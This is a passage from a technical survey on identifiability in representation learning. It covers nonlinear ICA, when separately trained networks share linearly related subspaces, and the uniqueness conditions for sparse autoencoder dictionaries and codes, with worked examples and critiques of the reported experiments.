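But what counts as content depends on how we pair the data. If we pair sentences with translations that always preserve the level of politeness, the shared block contains politeness as well as meaning, even if the two are unrelated. We also have to know the block's dimension in advance, because an encoder with too few outputs can keep any part of the content and discard the rest.

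### Restricting the mixing map

We can also restrict f instead of collecting more information. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved that in two dimensions, under some further assumptions, independence determines the sources up to a rotation if f is conformal, meaning that it preserves angles locally. Hyvärinen and colleagues show in their review that if f also preserves lengths, it must be a linear map plus a constant, so this restriction rules out nonlinear mixing.

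Gresele and colleagues propose a milder restriction. Small changes in two different sources must move x in perpendicular directions, but they may move it by different amounts. This excludes a large class of false solutions, including many of Darmois's, but Gresele and colleagues don't prove that it excludes every false solution. Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, instead assume sparsity, meaning that each source affects only some of the observed coordinates. Both approaches still assume that the sources are independent.

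### Factors that act on separate coordinates

Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, drop that assumption. They define a factor, which may have several dimensions, by how it acts on the observations. In their simplest case, two factors are mechanistically independent if no observed coordinate responds to both. Formally, for any direction a in one factor, any direction b in the other and every coordinate k,

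(∂xₖ/∂a)(∂xₖ/∂b) = 0.

Suppose one factor is the pair (a, b), the other is c, and the observed vector is

x = (a, b, a + b, c).

The first three coordinates depend only on (a, b), and the fourth depends only on c. If an analyst proposed the groups (a + c, b) and c, x₁ would equal the first group's first variable minus c. The proposal would fail because x₁ would depend on both groups. Any invertible change of variables within (a, b) would be acceptable, including a nonlinear one.

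As in ISA, the factors must also be irreducible. A factor is reducible if, at some point, its directions split into two sets that act on separate coordinates. In the example, the coordinate a + b prevents such a split. Without it, a would affect only x₁ and b only x₂, and an analyst could pair a with c and leave b by itself.

If all factors are independent and irreducible in this sense, any other description with the same number of groups and no shared coordinates must agree with the true one, up to order and an invertible map inside each group. The argument resembles the one for ISA. If a true factor contributed to two recovered groups, those groups would act on separate coordinates and so split the factor, contradicting irreducibility. This argument works near each point. To extend the result to the whole space, Matthes and colleagues need the set of possible factor values to be connected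 in suitable ways, as any convex open set is.

The theorem doesn't depend on how often each combination of values occurs. In ISA, the slightest dependence could merge two features into one block. Under this theorem, a and c would still be separate factors even if their correlation were 0.99. However, at every point in the space, each factor must be able to vary a little while the others stay fixed. Two features that are never active together don't meet this condition, because neither can vary while the other is active. Features that take only the values 0 and 1 don't meet it either.

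Exactness is also still necessary. We can draw a graph that links two source directions whenever some coordinate responds to both. The factors are the graph's connected components, so a single coordinate with a tiny response to both a and c puts them in the same factor.

We can also learn only a limited amount about planes from this theorem. If a factor with m dimensions affects exactly m coordinates, we can always choose m directions inside it that each change one coordinate, so the factor is reducible. A plane can therefore be irreducible only if it affects at least three coordinates. This means the factors must have fewer dimensions in total than the activation has coordinates, whereas ICA and ISA assume the two numbers are equal.

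Matthes and colleagues also prove versions that allow some overlap. In one, two sources may affect some of the same coordinates, provided neither source's set of coordinates contains the other's. In another, the table of responses must have fewer nonzero entries when the source axes follow the true factors than when they mix them. For one-dimensional sources, this holds if each source shares fewer than half of its coordinates with the others. In images, where the coordinates are pixels, such conditions can hold despite partial occlusion and shadows, but the strict version can't. An object visible only through its reflection violates the first condition.

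A different version requires the observation to be a sum of separate functions, one per factor. The usual hypothesis that an activation is a sum of feature vectors fits this requirement. However, the requirement can distinguish the true axes from others only if the functions are sufficiently curved, because a linear map is a sum of this kind in every basis.

No practical method can directly optimise the criterion for the condition on nonzero entries, so Matthes and colleagues tested a substitute that penalises every coordinate that responds to two groups. They trained autoencoders on synthetic data with two, three or five factors and five random seeds. When the factors shared few coordinates, a low penalty reliably indicated correct recovery. With more overlap, training more often ended in poor local minima.

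### How many samples would it take?

All these theorems assume unlimited data. Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, estimates how much is enough when an auxiliary variable is available. The proposed number of samples is proportional to

d/(ε²Δ),

where d is the number of sources and ε is one minus the average correlation between recovered and true sources. Δ measures how different the source distributions are for the two most similar values of u. Halving the error would take four times as many samples. Jiang compares this with an earlier analysis by Lyu and Fu from 2022, whose slower rate would imply sixteen times as many.

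The experiments don't support the formula well. Jiang reports that 5,000 samples are enough for an error of 0.10 with ten sources and Δ = 1. In another experiment with the same sample size, number of sources and Δ, the error was between 0.53 and 0.65, and longer training mostly made it worse. Across 15 training configurations, more data barely reduced the error at best, and in some configurations increased it. Even when training started near the true solution, going from 500 to 10,000 samples reduced the error only from 0.576 to 0.513, while the formula predicts a reduction by a factor of about 4.5, to 0.13.

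Jiang attributes the discrepancy to optimisation, which the theory assumes to be perfect or at least well behaved. That may be part of the cause, but the theory's condition on the sources is also too weak. It requires only that the source distributions differ between any two values of u. This would hold even if u changed only one source out of ten, and we could then mix the other nine with no detectable difference. A correct bound would need something like the variability condition.

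If we nevertheless applied Jiang's rule of 500 samples per source, 768 sources would need 384,000 samples, which is very few for a language model. The harder problems are finding a suitable u and training a network that reaches the right solution.

### What do a network's activations offer?

Text has time structure, and documents come with labels such as language, author and date. Position in a text has enough values to serve as u, but its effect may be too simple. If all features become more frequent along one common curve, every value of u gives a multiple of the same equation, but we need 1,536 independent equations for GPT-2 Small. Document labels probably have more varied effects, but they can't remove the dependence between mutually exclusive features.

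Using the next token as u has the same fault as using x₁ plus noise, even though the next token has tens of thousands of possible values and the activation doesn't fully determine it. Suppose the word "bank" is likely to follow if the text is about money or about a river. Once we know that the next word is "bank", evidence against money becomes evidence for a river, so features that were independent become dependent. A variable that influences the features is therefore a safer choice of u than one they influence.

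Paired sentences are the easiest to obtain, because a researcher can translate or paraphrase as many sentences as needed and run the network on both versions. Such pairs could support the claim that some part of the activation carries whatever the two versions share. To support a claim about tense or gender separately, the researcher would need to build pairs that share only that feature.

The encoder's output would also be a function of the activation, and that function may be nonlinear. Two activations with the same content therefore need not differ by a vector in any fixed subspace. To call the recovered block a feature subspace, we would also have to show that a linear projection of the activation recovers it.

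Whether sources have separate supports depends on the choice of coordinates. If the mixing is linear and we can choose any axes for activation space, then x′ = A⁻¹x gives every source its own coordinate for any invertible mixing matrix A. The condition is therefore informative only if something other than the analyst's choice determines the axes, as a ReLU does for the neurons it acts on. The residual stream is unlikely to have such axes, since its raw coordinates did no better than random rotations in Huang and Hahn's test.

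## Do separately trained networks contain the same subspaces?

The theorems about nonlinear mixing need an auxiliary variable, paired inputs or a restricted mixing map because they are about recovering hidden sources. It is easier to show that two trained networks agree with each other, because if both have learned the same outputs, those outputs already constrain their activations.

### The last layer

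A language model computes the probability that token y follows text x as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)ᵀg(y′)),

where f(x) is the activation at the last layer, with M coordinates, g(y) is a learned output vector for token y, and the sum runs over all tokens y′. The dot products f(x)ᵀg(y) are called logits. Many image classifiers have the same form, with classes in place of tokens. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that if two such models give the same probabilities, their last-layer activations differ only by an invertible linear map.

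The proof takes a few lines. Let f′ and g′ belong to the second model, and compare the probabilities of two tokens y and y₀. Their ratio is the same in both models, and the sum in the denominator cancels. Taking logarithms gives

(g(y) − g(y₀))ᵀf(x) = (g′(y) − g′(y₀))ᵀf′(x).

Now keep y₀ fixed, choose M other tokens, and make the M difference vectors the columns of a matrix L for the first model and L′ for the second. Then

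Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), so f(x) = Af′(x) with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

The matrix A doesn't depend on x, so one map works for every input. The last step requires L and L′ to be invertible, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. This condition requires at least M + 1 tokens, and GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and 768 coordinates.

Any linear readout of one model therefore has an equivalent in the other, since wᵀf(x) = (Aᵀw)ᵀf′(x). A subspace V of the second model's activations corresponds to the subspace AV in the first. The proof requires no assumptions about hidden sources or their independence.

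Roeder and colleagues tested how close real models come to this using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of two representations that correlate most strongly. The average correlation is 1 if each representation is a linear function of the other. For image models trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the average rose with the amount of data and the number of hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layers correlated much more strongly than three earlier layers.

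### Networks of different widths

The four GPT-2 models have activations of different widths, from 768 to 1,600 coordinates, so no invertible matrix relates them. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to models of different widths. A model's output depends on an activation only through its dot products with differences between output vectors, and some directions may not affect any of these products. If two models give the same probabilities, an invertible linear map relates the parts of their activations that do affect the output, so these parts must have the same dimension.

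Directions that don't affect the output can differ in any way between models. Suppose one model's last activation is (u, v), another's is (u, v, u²), and every output vector of the second model has a zero in third place. Both models can produce the same outputs, but a researcher could find a direction for u² only in the second. But Marconato and colleagues prove that certain linear properties of the part that does affect the output hold in all models with the same outputs or in none. One example is whether a linear probe on a text's activation can predict the model's answer to "Is the text written in English?"

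The requirement of equal dimension is one reason the exact theorem rarely applies. If one GPT-2 model uses all of its 768 dimensions to produce its output and another uses all of its 1,024, they can't have identical output distributions. Even two models of the same width will produce slightly different outputs after training. We therefore need to know whether nearly equal outputs imply nearly equivalent activations.

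### Similar outputs from different representations

Networks whose output distributions are close in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence don't necessarily contain the same subspaces. KL divergence is the average log ratio of the two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's. Suppose one classifier is almost certain that a photograph shows a truck, and gives "cat" a probability of one in a million and "ship" one in a billion. A second classifier swaps these two probabilities. The KL divergence is only about 0.000007 nats, but the log ratio of "cat" to "ship" changes from 6.9 to −6.9. Roeder and colleagues' proof relies on these log ratios.

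*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates their activations. The proof constructs such pairs by rearranging the clusters of inputs together with their output vectors, then lengthening the output vectors so that both models become more confident. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats, while the average canonical correlation between the models' activations never rose above 0.001.

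They found a similar rearrangement in two CIFAR-10 classifiers with two-dimensional representations. In one, the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in the other between the automobiles and the horses. The classifiers had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but an average canonical correlation of only 0.55. The pair shows that equally good models can have different representations, but it isn't an example of the theorem, because the KL divergence between the classifiers was about 1.1 nats, which isn't small. Representing ten classes in two dimensions also makes rearrangements more likely, because each cluster has few neighbours.

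A follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proves that the representations must be nearly linearly related if the logits themselves are close enough. How close they must be depends on the direction in which the logits vary least. A small KL divergence also limits the difference between logits if no token's probability falls below some minimum τ, but the limit is very loose:

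(logit distance)² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) × (KL divergence).

For 50,000 tokens, τ = 10⁻¹⁰ and a divergence of 0.01 nats, this allows a typical difference of about 2,000 per logit, far more than is possible with such probabilities. This matters for distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, usually by minimising the KL divergence. In the paper's experiments, small models preserved more of the concepts that a linear probe could read from the large model when they were trained to match its logits rather than to minimise the divergence.

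These are worst cases, and ordinary training may avoid them. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of five widths on a small synthetic task, and the wider ones had more similar outputs and representations. This agrees with the trend in Roeder and colleagues' image models. Neither result explains why training tends to produce similar solutions, so researchers still have to measure how similar two particular networks are.

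### Earlier layers

Interpretability researchers often study the middle layers of a network, whose activations pass through more nonlinear layers before the output. Nelson and colleagues prove a theorem for this case. Let f now be the activation at a middle layer and g the function that the later layers compute. Suppose g changes the distance between nearby activations by a factor from 1/(1 + L) to 1 + L.

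If two networks have the same output for every input, then g(f(x)) = g′(f′(x)), and when the later layers are invertible,

f′(x) = T(f(x)), where T is g followed by the inverse of g′.

T changes distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)², so for small L it nearly preserves them. A map that preserves all distances exactly is rigid, meaning that it combines a rotation or reflection with a shift. A theorem from geometry limits how far a map that nearly preserves distances can be from a rigid one. After the best rigid map, the remaining error between the two networks is at most

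c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where Δ is the largest distance between two activations and c depends only on the number of dimensions.

The theorem guarantees little unless the later layers preserve distances almost exactly. In three dimensions c is about 18.8, so if the later layers change distances by at most 1 per cent, the bound is 2.7Δ, which is larger than the whole cloud of activations. To guarantee an error below 10 per cent of Δ, the later layers would have to preserve distances to within about 0.0014 per cent. The theorem suggests that how much the later layers change distances should matter, but it doesn't guarantee agreement between real networks.

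It also assumes that the activations fill a convex region. A language model with a finite context window has finitely many inputs, so its activations are separate points.

Nelson and colleagues apply the theorem to language models by treating the last layer as the output, which creates a further problem. The proof needs both networks to have identical outputs, but Roeder and colleagues' theorem determines the last layer only up to a linear map. For example, if the later layers copy the activation in both networks, then L = 0, but one network's activations can still be a stretched version of the other's, with output vectors that compensate. No rigid map would then relate the two. We can repair the argument by treating the logits as the output, but then L must include any distortion that the output vectors cause. Otherwise, we can expect agreement only up to a nearly linear map.

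Another of their theorems applies ICA to two networks whose activations agree up to a linear map with error ε. Whitening each network's activations reduces the map to a rotation or reflection, and ICA then determines the axes up to order and sign. The final error is at most Kε + K′ε², where K and K′ are constants. The coordinates needn't be independent, but ICA's objective must have a clear optimum that is unique apart from the order and signs of the axes. K grows without limit as the optimum becomes flatter. The theorem therefore doesn't determine axes for a uniform ring or a Gaussian block, where the objective is the same at every angle.

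### Measuring agreement between trained networks

Nelson and colleagues first tested the role of L on autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then rebuild it. They trained pairs with different seeds to compress images of handwritten digits into two dimensions. The activation function multiplied negative values by a leak α, and the weight matrices were orthogonal, so α controlled how much the decoder could distort distances. Six values of α with ten seeds each gave 60 pairs, and they discarded 11 for poor reconstruction.

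As α approached 1, the measured distortion shrank and the error remaining after the best rigid map fell towards zero. The rest of the curve is more informative than its end point, because at α = 1 the autoencoder is linear with orthogonal weights, and two such networks that find the same plane can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

They then compared pretrained models in pairs. Two of the pairs were masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. The table gives the average error remaining after each kind of alignment, as a fraction of the largest distance between two representations.

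| Pair | Reordering and sign flips | Rigid map with scaling | Linear map | ICA, then reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M language models | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, pair 1 | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, pair 2 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18 image classifiers | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

For the language models, the linear map removed only 40 per cent of the error that remained after reordering, compared with about 80 per cent for the masked autoencoders. Nelson and colleagues nonetheless call the language models' linear alignment excellent. They measured all errors on the data they used to fit the maps, which favours the linear map because it has the most free parameters. Dividing by the largest distance also lets a single outlying input make every error look small.

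ICA closed between 25 and 59 per cent of the gap between reordering and the rigid map. It found its axes without using the pairing of inputs, so the networks share some structure that ICA can detect. Most individual axes probably still don't match closely, since the ICA error was well above that of the linear map in every pair of networks.

The masked autoencoders test the theorem about earlier layers, because a nonlinear decoder follows the representation being compared. For these networks, the linear map left less than half as much error as the rigid map, which suggests that they differ by some stretching or shearing as well as by a rotation. The Pythia and ResNet-18 comparisons don't test this theorem, because they used the last representation before the output.

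*Complete or Sparse* (2026) compared single neurons and found that those with more selective responses were more likely to have a counterpart in another network. This held for all twelve ordered pairs of four vision models, and more weakly for three language models. Some axes may therefore recur between networks, even though networks can produce the same outputs without sharing them.

Some studies report that an input has the same nearest neighbours in different networks, which is weaker evidence for shared subspaces. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that a nonlinear change to all distances leaves every set of neighbours the same if it preserves the order of the distances. Two networks can therefore agree perfectly on neighbours without any linear map between them.

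### Linear maps and perpendicular subspaces

If two networks are exactly equivalent and a linear map relates their activations, each feature subspace in one has a counterpart in the other. However, subspaces that are perpendicular in one network may not be perpendicular in the other.

Let network 1 have activation (a, b), where the features a and b have the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Apply the shear S, a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Network 2 then has activation (a + b, b). If an output vector in network 1 is (g₁, g₂), let its counterpart in network 2 be (g₁, g₂ − g₁). The logits are the same, because

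(a + b)g₁ + b(g₂ − g₁) = ag₁ + bg₂.

In network 2, feature a still has the direction (1, 0), but feature b now has the direction (1, 1), only 45 degrees away. A method that requires perpendicular directions can find both features in network 1 but not in network 2. If one of its directions in network 2 is (1, 0), the other must be (0, 1), which corresponds to (−1, 1) in network 1 and so mixes the two features.

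Even if a researcher knows the correct direction, (1, 0), the perpendicular projection of network 2's activation onto it is then a + b instead of a. Suppose the researcher replaces this component with the one from another input, whose features are a′ and b′. The activation becomes (a′ + b′, b), which corresponds to (a′ + b′ − b, b) in network 1. The first feature therefore differs from the intended value, a′, by b′ − b.

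Exactly one pair of perpendicular lines in network 1 stays perpendicular in network 2. The lines lie at about 58 and 148 degrees to the first axis, and their directions depend only on S, not on the features. A method that returned this pair in both networks would be perfectly consistent but would not have found either feature.

ISA avoids this problem because it allows any invertible linear map. If we apply it to two linearly related networks on the same inputs, the irreducible non-Gaussian blocks correspond, whatever the angles between blocks within each network. Engels and colleagues' definition allows only rotations, so it can split the plane in network 1 but not in network 2.

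Training may affect how much two real networks differ by stretching. Shi and colleagues study a linear autoencoder whose final linear layer can undo any invertible map of the representation. They prove that the training procedure determines this map, and therefore whether distances agree between runs. Experiments within this model confirmed the main predictions, but several of them failed in trained networks that didn't meet the theorem's assumptions.

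### When whitening repairs the mismatch

If an invertible linear map relates the activations of two networks, whitening both reduces the map to a rotation or reflection, just as it does for two sets of coordinates inside one block. Corresponding angles are then equal in the two networks, so a method that uses only the whitened activations and requires the subspaces to be perpendicular is solving the same problem in both. If that problem has a unique solution and the method finds it, the rotation or reflection maps the subspaces found in one network onto those found in the other.

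They are the correct feature subspaces only if features in different subspaces are uncorrelated. In the example, if a and b are uncorrelated, whitening makes their directions perpendicular in both networks. If their correlation is 0.5, the two lines meet at 60 degrees in both. A method that requires perpendicular lines would then make the same mistake in both networks, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

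Whitening also requires computing both covariances on the same inputs. It amplifies errors along directions with little variance, by a factor of 100 when the standard deviation is 0.01. For this reason, Nelson and colleagues skipped whitening in one set of experiments, where the representations had twice as many dimensions as there were true factors. If the networks have directions that don't affect the output, there may be no linear map between their full activations, and whitening can't create one.

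### Agreement is not correctness

Two networks can learn the same subspace because both make the same mistake. If every boat in the training photographs is on water, both networks may use a single direction for "boat on water", and comparing them would not reveal that boats and water are separate things. Roeder and colleagues' proof applies to any outputs the models have learned, even from randomly shuffled labels. Marconato and colleagues note that the linear properties they study could equally hold among strings of random characters. In Nelson and colleagues' digit experiment, autoencoders that reconstructed the images poorly could still agree closely with each other.

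Nelson and colleagues need stronger assumptions to show that a representation also matches the variables behind the data. The true factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, the process that turns them into data must nearly preserve distances, and the autoencoder must reconstruct its inputs perfectly. They tested the resulting method, an ordinary autoencoder followed by ICA, on four image datasets with known factors. One score measures the extent to which each recovered coordinate encodes a single true factor, with a maximum of 1. ICA raised it from 0.34 to 0.79 on simple rendered shapes, but only from 0.42 to 0.44 on photographs of a robot arm. They also used the true factors to choose the training settings, which isn't possible for a language model.

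Knowing the factors doesn't ensure a fair test either. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard recovery scores reflect what identifiability theory guarantees only when both the data and the encoder meet specific conditions.

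## What changes when there are more features than dimensions?

Superposition breaks the invertible mixing that ISA requires, and ISA then fails even if every feature is independent of all the others.

### Why ISA finds only one block

Suppose three independent, non-Gaussian features have directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ in one plane, no two of them parallel. To split the plane, we would need two linear coordinates that are statistically independent. Each coordinate can be zero along only one direction in the plane, so at least one of the three features affects both. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, that feature would have to be Gaussian, but none of the three is. The plane is therefore irreducible under ISA, even though three independent features produced it.

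The same counting argument works in d dimensions. If two complementary subspaces held independent parts of the activation, every feature direction would have to lie in one or the other. If every set of d feature directions is linearly independent, a subspace of dimension p contains at most p of them, so the two subspaces together contain at most d. With more than d features, no such split exists, and ISA returns the whole space as one block.

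Knowing the directions wouldn't be enough to recover the feature strengths either. If w₃ = w₁ + w₂, the strengths (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) give the same activation. In general, a matrix A with more columns than rows has some nonzero vector n with An = 0, and we can add any multiple of n to the sources without changing x. We also can't use the projection AᵢWᵢ to extract one group's contribution, because in this example the other features' directions already span the plane.

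### How sparsity restores uniqueness

If we know that only one feature is active at a time, (0, 0, 1) is the only possible answer in this example. More generally, let z and z′ be two codes for the same activation in a dictionary D, each with at most k active atoms. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. So if every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent, the two codes must be equal. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, call this the spark condition and note that it replaces invertibility. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. Computing it is NP-hard, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes, so nobody can check the condition directly on a large dictionary.

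Hillar and Sommer prove that the same condition also makes the dictionary unique, given enough samples. Samples that use the same k atoms lie in one k-dimensional subspace. Suppose a second dictionary of the same size can also represent each sample with k atoms. It has only finitely many sets of k atoms, so with enough samples from the subspace, k linearly independent samples must use the same set. That set therefore spans the same subspace. Intersecting these subspaces isolates the individual atoms. For example, the plane of atoms 1 and 2 meets the plane of atoms 1 and 3 in the line of atom 1. The two dictionaries can therefore differ only in the order and scale of their atoms.

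This argument doesn't require independent features. "Oven" and "butter" can be strongly correlated and still have separate atoms, as long as each also occurs in other combinations, whereas ISA would merge them. But the theorem does require every combination of k atoms to occur, so it doesn't apply when some features are mutually exclusive. One version requires k + 1 random samples from each combination, which comes to more than 10¹⁸² for an SAE like the one Gerasimov and colleagues trained, with 64 of 16,384 atoms active. Fewer might be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, so it can't show that any real SAE has found the right atoms.

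The theorem also compares only dictionaries of the same size, so even a unique dictionary is unique only for that size, which in practice the researcher chooses. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) studies which dictionaries minimise the SAE loss, assuming non-negative codes, a penalty on their total size and a perfect encoder. As the dictionary grows, the best solution divides the data more finely, until each ray of data (a set of activations that differ only in length) has its own atom. This fits the observation that a feature for base64 text in a small SAE splits into separate features for digits, letters and ASCII characters in a larger one.

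Dorrell also derives a condition that any two atoms must meet at an optimum. If the strength of atom 2 is rescaled so that its mean is zero and "off" is −1, then −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the atoms, must lie within the range of values that atom 2 takes while atom 1 is off. Suppose atom 1 is "animal" and atom 2 is "dog". Whenever "animal" is off, "dog" is off too, so the range is the single value −1. This means cos θ must be 1, so the two atoms must point in the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain a distinct "dog" atom that is active only when "animal" is, even if the network represents the hierarchy that way.

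### One vector with two equally sparse codes

SAEs never reconstruct activations exactly, so it isn't enough for 2k atoms to be linearly independent. If they are nearly dependent, two very different codes will have almost the same error. The simplest measure of the safety margin is mutual coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms:

μ = max |dᵢᵀdⱼ| over i ≠ j, for atoms of length one.

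Consider four atoms in a plane:

d₁ = (1, 0),  d₂ = (0, 1),  d₃ = (2, 1)/√5,  d₄ = (1, 2)/√5.

The vector (3, 3) equals both 3d₁ + 3d₂ and √5 d₃ + √5 d₄. Both codes are exact and non-negative, and each uses two atoms. With the same dictionary and the same error, one encoder could mark features 1 and 2 as present and another could mark features 3 and 4. A TopK SAE's sparsity constraint doesn't favour either code, because it only limits the number of active atoms. A penalty on total activity would favour d₃ and d₄, whose strengths add up to about 4.5 instead of 6.

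The coherence here is 2/√5, or about 0.89. For any code z with 2k active atoms,

‖Dz‖² ≥ (1 − (2k − 1)μ)‖z‖²,

so codes with k active atoms are unique if μ < 1/(2k − 1). With μ = 0.89, this guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1.

For large dictionaries the guarantee is too strict to be useful. *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing*, a survey, gives a lower limit called the Welch bound: n atoms in m dimensions have a coherence of at least

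√((n − m)/(m(n − 1))).

The lowest possible mutual coherence for 16,384 atoms in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions is about 0.035, which guarantees uniqueness for at most 14 active atoms. The SAE used 64, so no dictionary of that size could pass the test, however well it was trained.

Coherence is pessimistic because it assumes that every pair of atoms overlaps as badly as the worst pair. The restricted isometry property (RIP) looks at whole combinations instead. It requires

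(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with a given number of active atoms, so that the dictionary roughly preserves the length of sparse codes. If this holds for 2k active atoms with δ below 1, codes with k active atoms are unique, and a small difference in reconstruction implies a small difference in code. In the example with four atoms, z = (3, 3, −√5, −√5) gives Dz = 0, so no δ below 1 works.

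Random dictionaries usually have this property if the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times k log(n/k), a bound that Klindt and colleagues apply to neural networks. For the GPT-2 SAE, k log(n/k) is about 355, so 768 dimensions are enough if the constant is below about 2.2. The bound doesn't establish whether a trained dictionary has the property, because its atoms aren't random. Checking would mean going through every combination of atoms.

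### A stable dictionary can have unstable codes

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson and colleagues use a dictionary like the one above to prove that codes can differ even when the dictionary is the same. However, all the atoms in their dictionary lie in a k-dimensional subspace, so it could reconstruct real activations only if they lay in such a subspace too. The theorem proves that the problem can occur, but how often it does is an empirical question.

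Their positive result relaxes RIP so that it can be estimated. They require the inequality only for unions of the atoms active on one input with those active on another, rather than for every combination of atoms. If two SAEs satisfy this condition and reconstruct almost perfectly, their dictionaries and codes nearly agree, up to the order and signs of the atoms. The result also requires the combinations of active atoms to be varied enough. In particular, each atom must be the only one shared by some pair of inputs. The proof resembles Hillar and Sommer's, since it matches subspaces between the SAEs and then finds atoms where those subspaces intersect. While formalising the main argument in the proof checker Lean, with help from GPT-6 Astra, Nelson and colleagues found that one of their original assumptions was too weak and replaced it.

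"Almost perfectly" is a strict requirement. With k = 40, their conditions imply that the error on every input must be below about 0.7 per cent of the length of the largest activation, even in the best case. The SAEs they trained on a language model had a mean squared error of 0.15 to 0.18 on activations of length one, or a typical error of about 40 per cent. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that these SAEs agree, though it does suggest what to improve in an SAE.

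### The identifiable SAE

Nelson and colleagues change the standard TopK SAE in three ways. AbsTopK keeps the k largest entries by absolute value, so one atom can represent both a direction and its opposite. Their iSAE adds a penalty on overlap among the 2k atoms that respond most strongly to an input. The iSAE-ME also replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines its code over five steps, because a single linear map followed by a cut-off is often too simple to find the best sparse code.

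The first tests used synthetic activations, which were sparse sums of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. Matched atoms from two TopK runs had an average cosine of only 0.61. AbsTopK raised this to 0.94, but two runs still shared only about 26 of the 40 active atoms on a typical input. A slower sparse-coding algorithm applied to the same dictionaries found nearly identical codes, so the remaining mismatch came from the encoder. With the five-step encoder, both dictionaries and codes agreed almost perfectly between runs. The test puts TopK at a disadvantage, though, because the true features could have negative strengths. TopK would have needed two atoms per feature, or 8,192 in total, but it had only 4,096.

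Results on real activations were less clear. The table compares pairs of runs on the language model Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2, again with 4,096 atoms and k = 40. Overlap is the number of active atoms the two runs share, divided by the number active in at least one of them.

| Model and SAE | Squared error | Cosine between matched atoms | Overlap of active atoms | Distance between codes |
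|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.492 |
| Pythia, AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.212 |
| Pythia, iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.256 |
| Pythia, iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.297 |
| DINOv2, TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.442 |
| DINOv2, AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.424 |
| DINOv2, iSAE | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.372 |
| DINOv2, iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.451 |

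On real activations, the variants from Nelson and colleagues that have more stable dictionaries than TopK reconstruct worse, and the one that reconstructs better has a less stable dictionary and less overlap. The only partial exception is iSAE-ME on Pythia, whose codes are closer together than TopK's even though they share fewer active atoms. Nelson and colleagues nevertheless describe their variants as improving both stability and reconstruction over TopK. For Pythia, an overlap of 0.631 means two AbsTopK runs share about 31 of 40 active atoms, compared with 23 for TopK. Most of that gain comes from allowing negative strengths.

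On Pythia, the overlap penalty lowered the measure of overlap from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the 0.103 we would expect from random directions. The slower algorithm then found more consistent codes, but the SAE's own encoder found less consistent ones. A well-conditioned dictionary is therefore not enough for stable codes if the encoder can't make use of it. The variants also had no clear advantage in detecting known concepts with single atoms, as all four SAEs scored between 0.906 and 0.909.

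### Sums of curved features

All of this treats a feature as a single direction. Bhalla and colleagues extend the model to features that vary along a curve or surface, which they call a manifold. An activation is then a sum

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

over the few manifolds active on that input, where mᵢ is a position on manifold i. A manifold usually spans more dimensions than it has degrees of freedom. One angle determines a position on the weekday ring, but the ring spans a plane. A helix, the shape they report for years in Llama-3.1-8B, also has one degree of freedom and spans three dimensions. In this model, superposition means that the dimensions of all these spans add up to more than d.

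An SAE captures a manifold if a fixed group of atoms reconstructs every point on it to within a small error, and the group has no more atoms than the manifold's span has dimensions. Capturing a manifold is the sparse counterpart of finding an ISA block, and it leaves the same freedom to change axes within the subspace.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that a dictionary captures a manifold if k of its atoms span exactly the manifold's k-dimensional subspace, the reconstruction error is small, and the coherence of the whole dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1). The coherence condition requires every pair of atoms in the dictionary to be more than about 70.5 degrees apart if the manifold spans a plane, and more than about 78.5 degrees if it spans three dimensions, counting opposite directions as the same.

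The theorem assumes that the dictionary already contains the right atoms, and the proof does not show that training will find them. The theorem also applies only to a point on one manifold at a time. If four planes are active at once, the activation needs eight atoms, and a similar guarantee would require a coherence below 1/15.

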